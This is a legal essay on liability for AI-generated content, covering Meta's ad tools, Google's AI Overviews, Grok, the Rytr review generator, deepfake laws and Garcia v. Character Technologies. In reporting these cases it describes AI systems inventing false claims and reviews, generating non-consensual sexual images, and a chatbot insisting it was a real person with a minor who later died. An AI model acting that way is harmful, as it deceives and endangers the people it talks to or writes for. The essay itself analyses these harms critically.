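According to Baran and colleagues, the most important part of *Bouck* is that the judge called the text Meta's own creation, rather than saying only that Meta contributed to the scammers' ads. This matters because secondary liability usually depends on knowledge of the wrong, while someone who commits the wrong directly may be liable without that knowledge. Baran and colleagues give the example of the Lanham Act, a federal law under which businesses can sue over false advertising without proving intent. If a platform were the creator of an AI-written ad, they argue, a plaintiff would only need to show that the platform's tool had generated the false content.

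This probably overstates what the ruling did. Seeborg used the word "creation" to decide whether Section 230 applied, and a website can lose that protection by being responsible only "in part" for the content. The plaintiffs sued Meta mainly for helping the scammers, and never as the author of the fraud. A later court could accept that a platform partly created an ad, and so lacks Section 230 protection, but still treat the advertiser as the one who made the claim to the public. The Lanham Act would also do little for a defrauded investor or the buyer of a heart capsule, because consumers can't sue under it.

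### The argument that won and then lost

On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA), a ground unrelated to Section 230. Congress passed SLUSA in 1998 because investors were avoiding strict federal rules on securities class actions by suing under state law. The act bars large class actions under state law that allege a misrepresentation "in connection with" buying or selling a nationally traded security. The *Bouck* plaintiffs had brought a class action under California law over such a stock.

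To defeat Meta's Section 230 defense, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta itself wrote some of the false statements. Meta now accepted this for the sake of argument, and said that if it had written false statements that led people to buy shares, this was a securities fraud case and SLUSA barred it.

The plaintiffs replied that the ads had not mentioned China Liberal Education and had only drawn people into the chat groups. Following the Supreme Court's *Troice* decision (2014), Seeborg considered whether the falsehood had made a significant difference to someone's decision to buy. By the plaintiffs' own account it had, because they would not have joined the groups without the apparent endorsement of someone like Subramanian. Seeborg compared the case to an earlier one in which investors accused Citigroup of making a fraudster look legitimate. He wrote that the plaintiffs were "trying to have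 it both ways", because if the false statements mattered, SLUSA applied, and if they did not, the claims failed anyway.

Goldman calls it the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo" when the argument that gets a plaintiff around Section 230 ensures that the rest of the case fails. The phrase fits the securities cases, but SLUSA covers only large class actions about nationally traded securities. It doesn't stop an investor from suing alone, and it doesn't apply to claims about supplements.

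The dismissal left the plaintiffs free to sue again under federal securities law. Goldman doubts that they will, because such claims are hard to plead and Meta would be difficult or impossible to hold liable. Private investors can't sue someone merely for aiding a securities fraud. They have to show that the defendant itself made the false statement, knowingly or recklessly. In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. A scammer who accepts the AI's draft and pays to run it seems to have that authority. Meta could therefore have written enough of an ad to lose Section 230 protection without being its maker under securities law, which would leave these investors with no class claim. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* warns that platforms whose AI generates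 investment ads now face a federal fraud question for the first time.

On July 17 Judge William Orrick dismissed two similar suits over other Chinese stocks, *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*. WilmerHale (2026), the law firm that defended Meta, reported that its team had defeated the claim that Meta's targeted advertising tools made it an integral participant in the fraud. But Orrick, agreeing with Seeborg, based his ruling on SLUSA, the securities statute. The investors had filed notices of appeal by August 7, according to *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026). The Ninth Circuit could decide those appeals on SLUSA alone, without reaching the question about AI.

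The *Suddeth* plaintiffs filed an amended complaint but dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had taken place only inside WhatsApp groups. Meta called the concession "fatal", according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). At a hearing in August, the judge described Meta's arguments as "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

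A complaint filed against Meta in May avoids the securities problem by describing a different injury. BLB&G's *Initial Complaint* (2026) alleges that scam ads bring Meta about $7 billion a year, that scammers' bids raise ad prices for legitimate businesses, and that Advantage+ Creative helps scammers develop their ads. A business that overpaid for advertising hasn't bought a security, so SLUSA should not bar its claim.

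The supplement buyer would also avoid the problems that defeated or threatened the claims in *Bouck*. The capsule is not a stock, and a stroke is a physical injury, so the economic loss rule would not apply. The dispute would be over the headline. The network would argue that the agency's text had already compared the capsule with prescription drugs and that its AI merely shortened the claim. The buyer's lawyers would point to the words "your blood pressure pills", which appear nowhere in that text and come close to advising readers to switch. If a court followed *Bouck*, the network would probably have to defend against the claim, but the buyer would still have to prove that the network was careless.

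A platform that loses a Section 230 argument early may have to go through a trial before it can appeal. On August 10 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by Meta in a case that state attorneys general had brought over features that allegedly harm children. The court treated Section 230 as a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026) said that the court had also refused to postpone the trial. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that much of the law's value to websites lay in ending weak cases before they became expensive. After the August ruling, an early decision like the one in *Bouck* puts more pressure on a platform to settle.

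### Suing over a broken promise

In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), another group of Facebook users, who said they had lost money to scam ads, tried to avoid the question of who wrote the ads by arguing that Meta had broken its promise to act against such ads. The Ninth Circuit held that if Meta had bound itself by contract to fight scams, that duty was "unrelated to Meta's publisher status", so Section 230 did not bar a claim for breaking the promise.

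The remaining dispute is over whether Meta promised anything. Its 2021 terms said that if it learned of harmful conduct, "we will take appropriate action". In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White found that such provisions were clear promises, and Meta appealed. Seeborg's ruling in *Bouck* and the ruling in *Suddeth* treated the terms at issue as mere aspirations, such as an "aim" to protect users. Differences in wording explain part of the disagreement. In *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), Jain and Wiley, writing for consumer groups that support the users, urge the appeals court to hold Meta to the ordinary meaning of its terms. Meta calls the language a general monitoring policy that nobody can enforce. The users also argue that Meta can't use its liability disclaimer to escape the promise, Dinzeo reports in *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims* (2026).

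A contract claim works whether a person or a model wrote the ad, so it helps victims who can't find out which. But Meta writes the contract, so it can weaken its promises in the next version by replacing "will" with "aim to".

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court has held Google directly responsible for what its AI wrote in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, overviews for searches combining a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam" described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid and frequent name changes. The publisher and one of its companies said Google's AI had confused them with unrelated businesses. Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested this search to people who typed in the publisher's name.

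The publishers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. A search on February 10 had still produced much the same text.

On May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making or spreading most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically and was liable only if it failed to act on notice of an obvious violation. It also pointed to real complaints from the publisher's customers on review sites. The court held that the overviews were Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the protections European law gives hosts and search engines.

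PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for denying the privilege. The overviews use their own wording, they include claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would have left people harmed by AI-generated falsehoods without a legal remedy. The second reason is the most persuasive, because a search engine can't be passing on someone else's claim if no source makes it. That reason is also close to the American test of material contribution.

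In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno observes that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. The theory is also unsettled. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google has contested the decision. The order was a preliminary injunction, so it requires Google to stop repeating the claims but not to pay damages.

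A court in Berlin reached a different result days later, on June 1. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this view and warns that providers would tend to block too much if they had to answer for every generated response as their own statement. The two decisions concerned different kinds of claim, and courts might reconcile them by asking whether the sources support the summary. A search engine is still close to an intermediary when it accurately condenses a false article, but it makes a new statement when it combines two companies' histories into an accusation.

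Grünecker thinks the Munich court's approach to complaints may matter more in practice. Once someone reports a potentially unlawful statement, the provider may have to check it against the sources, even if the error is not obvious. This duty seems reasonable for Google, which has both the generated text and the pages it drew on, while the injured company often has only a screenshot.

### When one group makes the images and spreads them

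In *Bouck* the scammers gave Meta's AI a lie to improve, and in the Munich case Google's AI produced a false claim from web pages. *Doe v. xAI*, a proposed class action, concerns Grok, xAI's model, which created sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The pictures spread on X, xAI's sister social network.

xAI can argue that its users asked for the images, as Meta argued that scammers had asked for the ads. That argument is weaker here. A fraudulent promise is already false when the scammer types it, but a request for a sexualised picture of someone is not itself the picture. The image is what violates the person's rights, and Grok made it. Under the material contribution test, xAI would therefore have difficulty claiming Section 230's protection for the generation of the image.

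X has a better argument for protection if a user downloads an image and posts it, because X is then carrying a user's post, much as Meta carried the scammers' uploads in *Suddeth*. Its argument is weaker when Grok itself publishes the image in a reply on X, since no user supplied the finished picture. Even then, xAI's part in making the image would not automatically remove X's protection, because courts normally treat companies in the same group as separate legal persons.

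## When does a tool's maker answer for what its customers publish?

In the supplement case, the ad-writing app supplied the text, and the agency chose to publish it. The FTC can pursue companies in the app maker's position under a theory called means and instrumentalities, under which a company breaks the federal ban on deception if it gives others the means to deceive consumers. The FTC applied this theory to an AI writing tool called Rytr in 2024, but withdrew the case fifteen months later under new leadership.

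### Wool labels, punch boards and clocks

The theory goes back to *Winsted Hosiery* (1922). A clothing company had sold garments falsely labeled as wool. The shops knew the truth, so the company argued that it had misled nobody. The Supreme Court held it responsible anyway, because it had equipped the shops to mislead their customers.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces how the FTC later used the theory. The agency pursued suppliers of mislabelled art, makers of punch boards that shops used to run illegal lotteries, and promoters of pyramid schemes who wrote false sales pitches for their recruits to repeat. In each case, either the product had no honest use or the supplier itself had written the lie.

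*Waltham Watch* (1963) was a harder case because licensing a trademark is normally harmless. A clockmaker had licensed its famous name to a company that used it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's. The court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the fraud and did nothing to stop it.

Ferguson concedes that the doctrine gets less coherent the closer one looks. The FTC has described it as a form of direct liability, while courts in the punch board cases described it as aiding and abetting. As in *Bouck*, the label matters because a helper usually has to know about the wrong to be liable, while a direct wrongdoer may not. AI writing tools are hard to classify because they help customers write but also supply the words.

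### What Rytr's review feature did

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including ones for emails, product descriptions and search ads. One function, "Testimonial & Review", wrote customer reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, its user chose a language, tone and level of creativity, typed a few keywords, and received up to three versions to copy. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month.

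The software made up details the user had not supplied. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and got a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. Another asked for a review of a roofing company after an inspection. In the opening of that review, the supposed reviewer claimed to be a roofer who had used the company for more than two years.

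The FTC also had usage records showing that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of more than 50 an hour.

In September 2024, the FTC charged Rytr with providing the means and instrumentalities of deception and with engaging in an unfair practice by offering its review feature. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency argued that the feature had little or no legitimate use and would flood the market with fake reviews.

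Rytr settled, and FTC commissioners voted three to two for the final order of December 2024, which barred it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. In *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, the law firm Kelley Drye had described the case as a departure from the FTC's earlier arguments.

### The two dissents

Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, voted against the case from the start. Ferguson argued that if it were illegal to sell something that a customer could use to deceive, every maker of pencils, typewriters and billboards would be breaking the law. He drew support from copyright law. In *Sony* (1984), the Supreme Court protected the makers of video recorders because people could use the recorders lawfully, although many did not. In *Grokster* (2005), it held that file-sharing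 companies could be liable because they had distributed their software to promote piracy. Ferguson also warned that punishing a company for offering a tool that helps people write threatens free speech.

He accepted that the FTC may act against a toolmaker if its product has no reasonable lawful use, or if it knows or has reason to know what a customer will do with the product. The FTC had recently taken the same view of impersonation scams. It first proposed to prohibit anyone from supplying the means of impersonation, but dropped the provision after commenters objected that it would punish suppliers who didn't know about the scams. In March 2024 it proposed a new version with a knowledge condition.

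Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, distinguished drafts from published reviews and argued that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a Rytr review. A user reading the dog shampoo draft might remember that their own dog had started shedding more, and correct the text. She also thought it odd that a tool meant for copying without checking would offer three drafts to compare.

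### What knowledge does the FTC now require?

By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman. A White House plan had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and on December 22 the agency set the Rytr order aside by a vote of two to zero. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

- It provides deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
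- It provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- It "knows, or has reason to know" that the person it supplies will use the product or service to violate the ban on deceptive and unfair practices.

The maker's knowledge is an express condition of liability only for tools that have honest uses. The maker must know, or have reason to know, of the particular customer's deception, so knowing that some users write fake reviews is not enough. "Reason to know" covers a company that should have recognized the deception from information it already had. The FTC found the complaint against Rytr inadequate because it never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the reviews to deceive anyone, or even that customers had published them.

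The order has limited authority because no court ruled on the case and a later Commission could return to the 2024 view. The FTC also wrote that there are "at least" three situations, so its list is not exhaustive.

### Is a writing tool like a pencil?

The pencil comparison weakens the broadest version of the 2024 case, because Rytr's subscribers got all 43 functions for one price and many presumably never wrote a fake review. The ban would also have achieved little, because it covered only services dedicated to reviews or promoted for writing them. Rytr could have kept a general writing tool that produced the same dog shampoo review on request, as any chatbot can.

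The comparison to a pencil fails because the software invented details. The person who typed two short phrases about a roofing company had made no claim about their trade, so if the review was false, the falsehood came from the software. In 2025 the FTC answered that nobody had accused Rytr of creating deceptive marketing material itself. But in its 2024 complaint, the FTC had alleged that the service "created false and deceptive written content". The two positions are consistent only if AI text belongs to the customer until the customer publishes it. Three months later, in *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg called the text from Meta's advertising tool Meta's own creation. He was applying Section 230 and not the FTC's rules, so the decisions don't formally conflict, but they differ on who writes what a model generates.

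Holyoak's argument about drafts is convincing for someone reviewing one bottle of shampoo, but not for 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month, because nobody could have owned and tried them all. Rytr had those figures in its records. If the FTC had found some of the reviews online and accused Rytr of continuing to serve those customers, the case would have fitted the knowledge standard the FTC now applies. Instead, the FTC attacked the whole feature, which was a harder case to defend.

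A different design might also have addressed much of the complaint. The tool could have had users enter their opinion of the shampoo, or left blanks for details only they knew. A tool that collects facts from the user is much easier to defend as a drafting aid than one that makes them up.

The builder of the ad-writing app in the supplement case is probably not liable to the FTC under these rules, because the customer and the brief were ordinary and the builder had no reason to expect a false ad. That would change if customers had repeatedly complained about invented trials and the builder had kept the same template. An advertiser can break the deception rule without meaning to, so a builder can have reason to know that an honest but careless customer will break it. The person who had the stroke could not sue on this theory, or under any other part of the federal ban.

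### Apps that undress people

The law much more readily holds a maker responsible when the tool's main purpose is wrongful. Nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are the clearest example, and lawmakers have taken three approaches to them.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, goes furthest up the supply chain. It lets the person depicted sue whoever runs a "deepfake pornography service", meaning one whose primary purpose is to create such images. The law treats the operator as having created and disclosed the images, and presumes the operator knew the person had not consented unless the operator produces that person's express written agreement. Terms of use that forbid non-consensual images are no defence.

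The law also reaches people who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid, the creation and disclosure of the images. A company that provides a service on which the app depends is presumptively liable if it receives sufficient evidence from a victim or public prosecutor and fails to cut the app off within 30 days. The notice must name the app, describe the service in general terms and include contact details. If a nudification app gets its images from a model that it rents through a reseller, both the reseller and the model developer seem to provide such a service, although neither would normally know about the app until someone told them.

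A victim can choose between actual losses and a statutory award of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work. The upper limit rises to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The victim can also seek the defendant's profits. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice. The law exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, which may help a company that only hosts the app's website. A company whose model generates the picture has a weaker claim to that protection.

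App stores may be the most effective place to intervene. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 such apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

The U.S. federal approach focuses on publication. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. If the person is an adult, the publication must also cause harm or be intended to, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the person is a child, prosecutors must prove an intent such as humiliation or sexual gratification, and the maximum is three years.

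Platforms have a separate duty under the Take It Down Act to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, even if they did not previously know about it, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC (2026) began enforcing this duty in May 2026, with penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. The act does not specifically name toolmakers. An app that creates a fake nude and gives it only to the user does not publish it and, in most cases, is not a platform that the removal duty covers.

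The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Anyone who puts a system on the market breaches the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make this material. They also breach it if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

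The ban covers general image generators as well as nudification apps. Whether a company breaks it depends on what the company should have foreseen and what it did about it, not on what it knew about any customer. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A business or other professional user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material, so an accidental result doesn't count.

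While legislators were drafting the ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse their systems or break through the protections, and was particularly concerned about open-source developers. The final text reflects most of this position. Companies must still correct misuse that they observe or that others report, but the recitals limit this duty to what is reasonable for the system, which depends partly on whether it is open source. This allowance is necessary because a developer can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it.

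The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. That is too soon to judge the law, but anonymous operators have little reason to fear such a fine. It is a more credible threat to large companies whose general tools lack safeguards.

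### Tools that copy a voice

A voice-cloning program usually has lawful uses, such as dubbing films or restoring speech to people who have lost it, so banning the technology would go too far. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, instead distinguishes tools by purpose. It makes people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness if they know the person did not authorise it. It also makes a company liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation, and this provision has no express knowledge requirement.

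That provision is probably narrower than it first appears. A general voice cloner works the same way whether or not the speaker has given permission, so its maker will argue that unauthorised copying is not the tool's primary function. The maker of an app that offers unlicensed voices of famous singers would have much more trouble making that argument.

The federal NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in April 2025, would draw this line more explicitly. It would apply to people who publish unauthorised digital replicas, and to companies that offer products primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. The 2025 text generally requires actual knowledge that a replica is unauthorised, or wilful avoidance of that knowledge. Under that wording, the makers of most general voice tools would face little risk of liability.

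### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. This is one of the few cases in which the public learned who nearly every person and company involved was.

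| Party | Part in the calls | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer, political consultant | Ordered the recording and organised the calls | $6 million federal fine; acquittal on all state criminal charges; $22,500 civil judgment |
| Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans | Made the audio for $150 | No fine or charge |
| ElevenLabs, voice-tool company | Supplied the cloning software | Suspended Carpenter's account; no fine |
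| Life Corporation, calling company | Sent out the calls | Cease-and-desist order from the state |
| Lingo Telecom, telephone carrier | Put the calls on the network | $1 million settlement |

Kramer admitted organising the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the recording never named Biden. A jury acquitted him in June 2025.

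The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, and he said he would not pay. The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call also sued him, and in 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay the voters a total of $22,500. The criminal and civil results are compatible because prosecutors had to prove specific state crimes beyond reasonable doubt and the civil plaintiffs did not.

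The two large sums had little to do with AI. The FCC fined Kramer for falsifying the caller ID. It pursued Lingo, the carrier, for giving the calls the highest level of caller ID verification without adequately checking that the caller had a right to use the number. The FCC first proposed a $2 million penalty, and Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to stricter checks. Both cases could have gone ahead in much the same way if Kramer had hired a human impressionist.

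Lingo already had a duty to verify callers before anyone misused the number, so the FCC did not have to prove that Lingo knew what was in the recording. ElevenLabs had no comparable legal duty to verify whose voice a customer was copying. Carpenter told reporters that he made the clone in less than 20 minutes for about a dollar and did not know how Kramer would distribute it. If he didn't know, ElevenLabs, which rented him the software, had even less reason to know.

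Under the FTC's standard in the Rytr order, ElevenLabs would therefore probably not be liable, and the Tennessee provision on tools would fit a general voice cloner poorly. A test like the EU's would have been more demanding, though the EU's own test applies only to sexual material. Someone was bound to try cloning the president's voice in an election year, and ElevenLabs could block it, since it introduced a safeguard against cloning leading candidates' voices around the time of the scandal. But a list of blocked voices protects presidents much better than school principals or county clerks, whose voices are unlikely to be on it.

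## When does a model developer answer as the supplier of a component?

ElevenLabs rented its voice tool directly to the customer who cloned the president's voice. Developers of general-purpose models are often further from the harm, because their model runs inside a product that another company sells under its own name. Product liability law has long had a rule for businesses in that position, although courts developed it in cases about plastics, valves and car parts. Product liability deals mainly with physical injury, so a claim by the supplement buyer who had a stroke fits naturally.

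### The American rule

The rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement binds no one, but state courts often adopt its rules. Under section 5, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

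- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Suppose a company supplies brake discs to a carmaker. If the discs crack in normal use, the supplier is liable even if it knew nothing about the car. If the discs are sound but too small for the car's weight, the carmaker is liable for the crash. The supplier shares that liability only if its engineers played a substantial part in fitting the discs to the car.

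Under American law, a product's design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A missing warning can also make a product defective.

### Why suppliers of general-purpose parts get protection

DuPont made Teflon, and a small company named Vitek bought it to make jaw implants. The implants broke up inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. In *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon had many safe uses, the danger came from using it in a joint that grinds and bears weight, and DuPont had not designed the implant.

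This protection exists mainly because a supplier can't be an expert in every product that uses its material. If DuPont had to answer for every product containing Teflon, it would need to know as much about jaw surgery as about plastics and second-guess customers who specialize in that field. The protection also helps keep materials available. Some companies stopped selling materials to implant makers after suits like these, and Congress gave such suppliers extra protection in 1998.

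Both reasons apply only partly to AI models. An app builder knows its own app and customers better than the developer does, but it is less able to find the hazard because it can only sample a model's behaviour and has no specification to check it against. A developer that runs its model on its own servers also keeps far more control than DuPont had, because it can change the model for every customer at once, while DuPont couldn't change the Teflon after delivery.

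The Teflon case also shows that protecting component suppliers can leave injured people without compensation. The company that designed the implant had no money, and the supplier that did was protected because it had not designed the implant. The supplement buyer could face the same problem if a three-person start-up made the ad-writing app.

### Google and Character.AI

In the leading AI case on component suppliers, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Setzer, who lived in Florida, began using the company's app, Character.AI, in April 2023. The app lets people talk to AI characters, and he became intensely attached to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024.

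Google did not make or sell the app. But the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a language model named LaMDA, which Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and started Character Technologies. From May 2023 Google supplied the company with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google received a licence to its model and rehired the founders.

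In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims continue, including the claim that Google was a component manufacturer. Google had argued that the app contained none of its parts, so she had to decide which of Garcia's allegations described a supplied part.

Garcia alleged that the model "was invented and initially built at Google". Conway held that this did not make Google a component supplier if it meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She relied on *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which the court refused to treat brand-name drug companies as component suppliers merely because makers of generic drugs had chosen to copy their labels.

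Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design and development of Character.AI. Conway accepted this allegation as enough because, if true, it meant Google had given the company something specific.

Conway then considered whether Google had taken a substantial part in the integration. Garcia alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's cloud service and specialised chips. Conway contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a seat maker had worked with Saturn to design the seats for its 1995 cars. The court in that case held that this collaboration was not substantial participation, because most components are meant to work inside an assembled product. Conway thought Google's alleged involvement was considerable enough to support the claim.

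This is the least convincing step in the ruling. The seat maker had shaped its seats for a particular car, while Google's chips can run almost anyone's model. Character.AI needed chips to run, but it also needed electricity, and nobody would say that the power company helped design it. The allegation that Google contributed to the model's design fits section 5 much better. A later court could easily accept the theory against a company that shared a model and reject it against one that only rented out computers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* takes the ruling to mean that "the entire AI supply chain" could end up in court, which is probably too broad.

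Garcia alleged a more specific defect, that the model's human manner made the app dangerous. Characters stuttered, said "uhm", and often insisted that they were real people. Google employees had warned in connection with LaMDA that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text, and Garcia alleged that her son had done so.

### Helping while knowing

Conway also allowed Garcia's claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies to proceed. A component manufacturer can be liable without knowing about a defect, but aiding and abetting requires knowledge and substantial assistance, as in *Bouck*, so carelessness about warning signs is not enough.

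Conway reasoned that if Character Technologies had built its app on LaMDA, Google could plausibly have known the app was defective, because its internal research had looked into the model's dangers. That is a reasonable inference at an early stage of the case, but a jury might have wanted more, since Google's research on its own unreleased model doesn't show what it knew about another company's finished app.

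A company accused of assisting in a harm usually argues that it sold an ordinary service. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this defence in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the terrorist group ISIS had used social networks in the same way as everyone else. Conway treated Google's services differently because Google allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies' needs and offered them only to highly sophisticated customers. A developer that sells the same API to any paying customer is much closer to Twitter's position.

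Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability wrong, since the maker of a defective product can be liable without knowing about the defect. Conway rejected this because a plaintiff can still show that the helper knew about the defect.

### How much the ruling settles

A court ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Conway did not find that Google had supplied a component or that the app had caused the death. Google disputed the facts as well as the law, telling Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

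The Garcia ruling is one trial judge's decision on untested allegations, and no higher court reviewed it. A request for an early appeal failed in July 2025, the National Law Review noted, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

Later cases don't seem to have taken the component question further. In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Those suits concern ChatGPT, and OpenAI makes both the model and the app, so the court can decide them without addressing when a component supplier is liable.

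### Three kinds of model supplier

In the supplement case, the developer sells API access to everyone on standard terms. It publishes instructions, answers support questions and never learns what most customers build. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component is not substantial participation by itself. The developer is even further removed from the ad-writing app because the app gets the model through a reseller.

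The buyer would have to argue that the model was defective because it invented a clinical trial when the brief mentioned no research. They would need to describe a reasonable alternative, such as a model that leaves a gap or asks for a source before it writes a medical claim. That argument is plausible because language models are well known for inventing sources, and writing advertising copy is a common use for them. The developer would reply that customers want a model that can make things up, for example to write fiction. That reply is somewhat weakened because a request for a short story looks quite different from a request for a heart capsule ad, and a developer can train the model to handle them differently.

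The developer's position changes if its engineers tuned a special version of the model for the app. If they trained it on the builder's most successful ads, many of which cited studies, the model would learn to cite studies whether or not any existed. The engineers would then have taken part in the step that made the app dangerous. The developer could still argue from *Bearint*, where the seat maker had also worked closely with its customer. The result would probably depend on who chose the training ads and who decided what to test before launch. If the customer had only uploaded the ads to a standard tuning service, the developer would look more like an ordinary API seller.

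Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Such a developer has no part in designing the products that strangers build, so substantial participation is very unlikely. Conway's treatment of public technology also seems to help the developer, but the comparison is imperfect. Someone who downloads weights has the actual component, while the generic companies in *Levine* copied information and Garcia's weaker allegation was about similar technology.

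A claimant could in principle argue that an open model was defective from the start. They would have to show that the developer was in the business of distributing such components, which may exclude a university that posts a model for research. They would also have to show that the fault was in the model at release and was not introduced by someone who later removed its refusals. It's fair to spare developers liability for such changes, but there is less reason to spare them liability for the model's original faults, because only they could have fixed those before release.

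### Is a general model a raw material?

Developers would have even more protection from liability if courts treated models as raw materials. Under the Restatement's commentary, a basic material such as sand, gravel or kerosene cannot have a defective design, so whoever puts it to a bad use is to blame. A general model somewhat resembles a raw material, since thousands of businesses buy the same one and turn it into very different products.

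A model developer differs from a supplier of sand because it makes many choices about how its product behaves. It selects the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse and rewards some kinds of answer over others. Teflon is a better comparison, because DuPont had engineered it and was still protected from liability as a component supplier. But Teflon was not dangerous until Vitek used it in jaw implants, whereas a model can invent a clinical trial before any customer modifies it.

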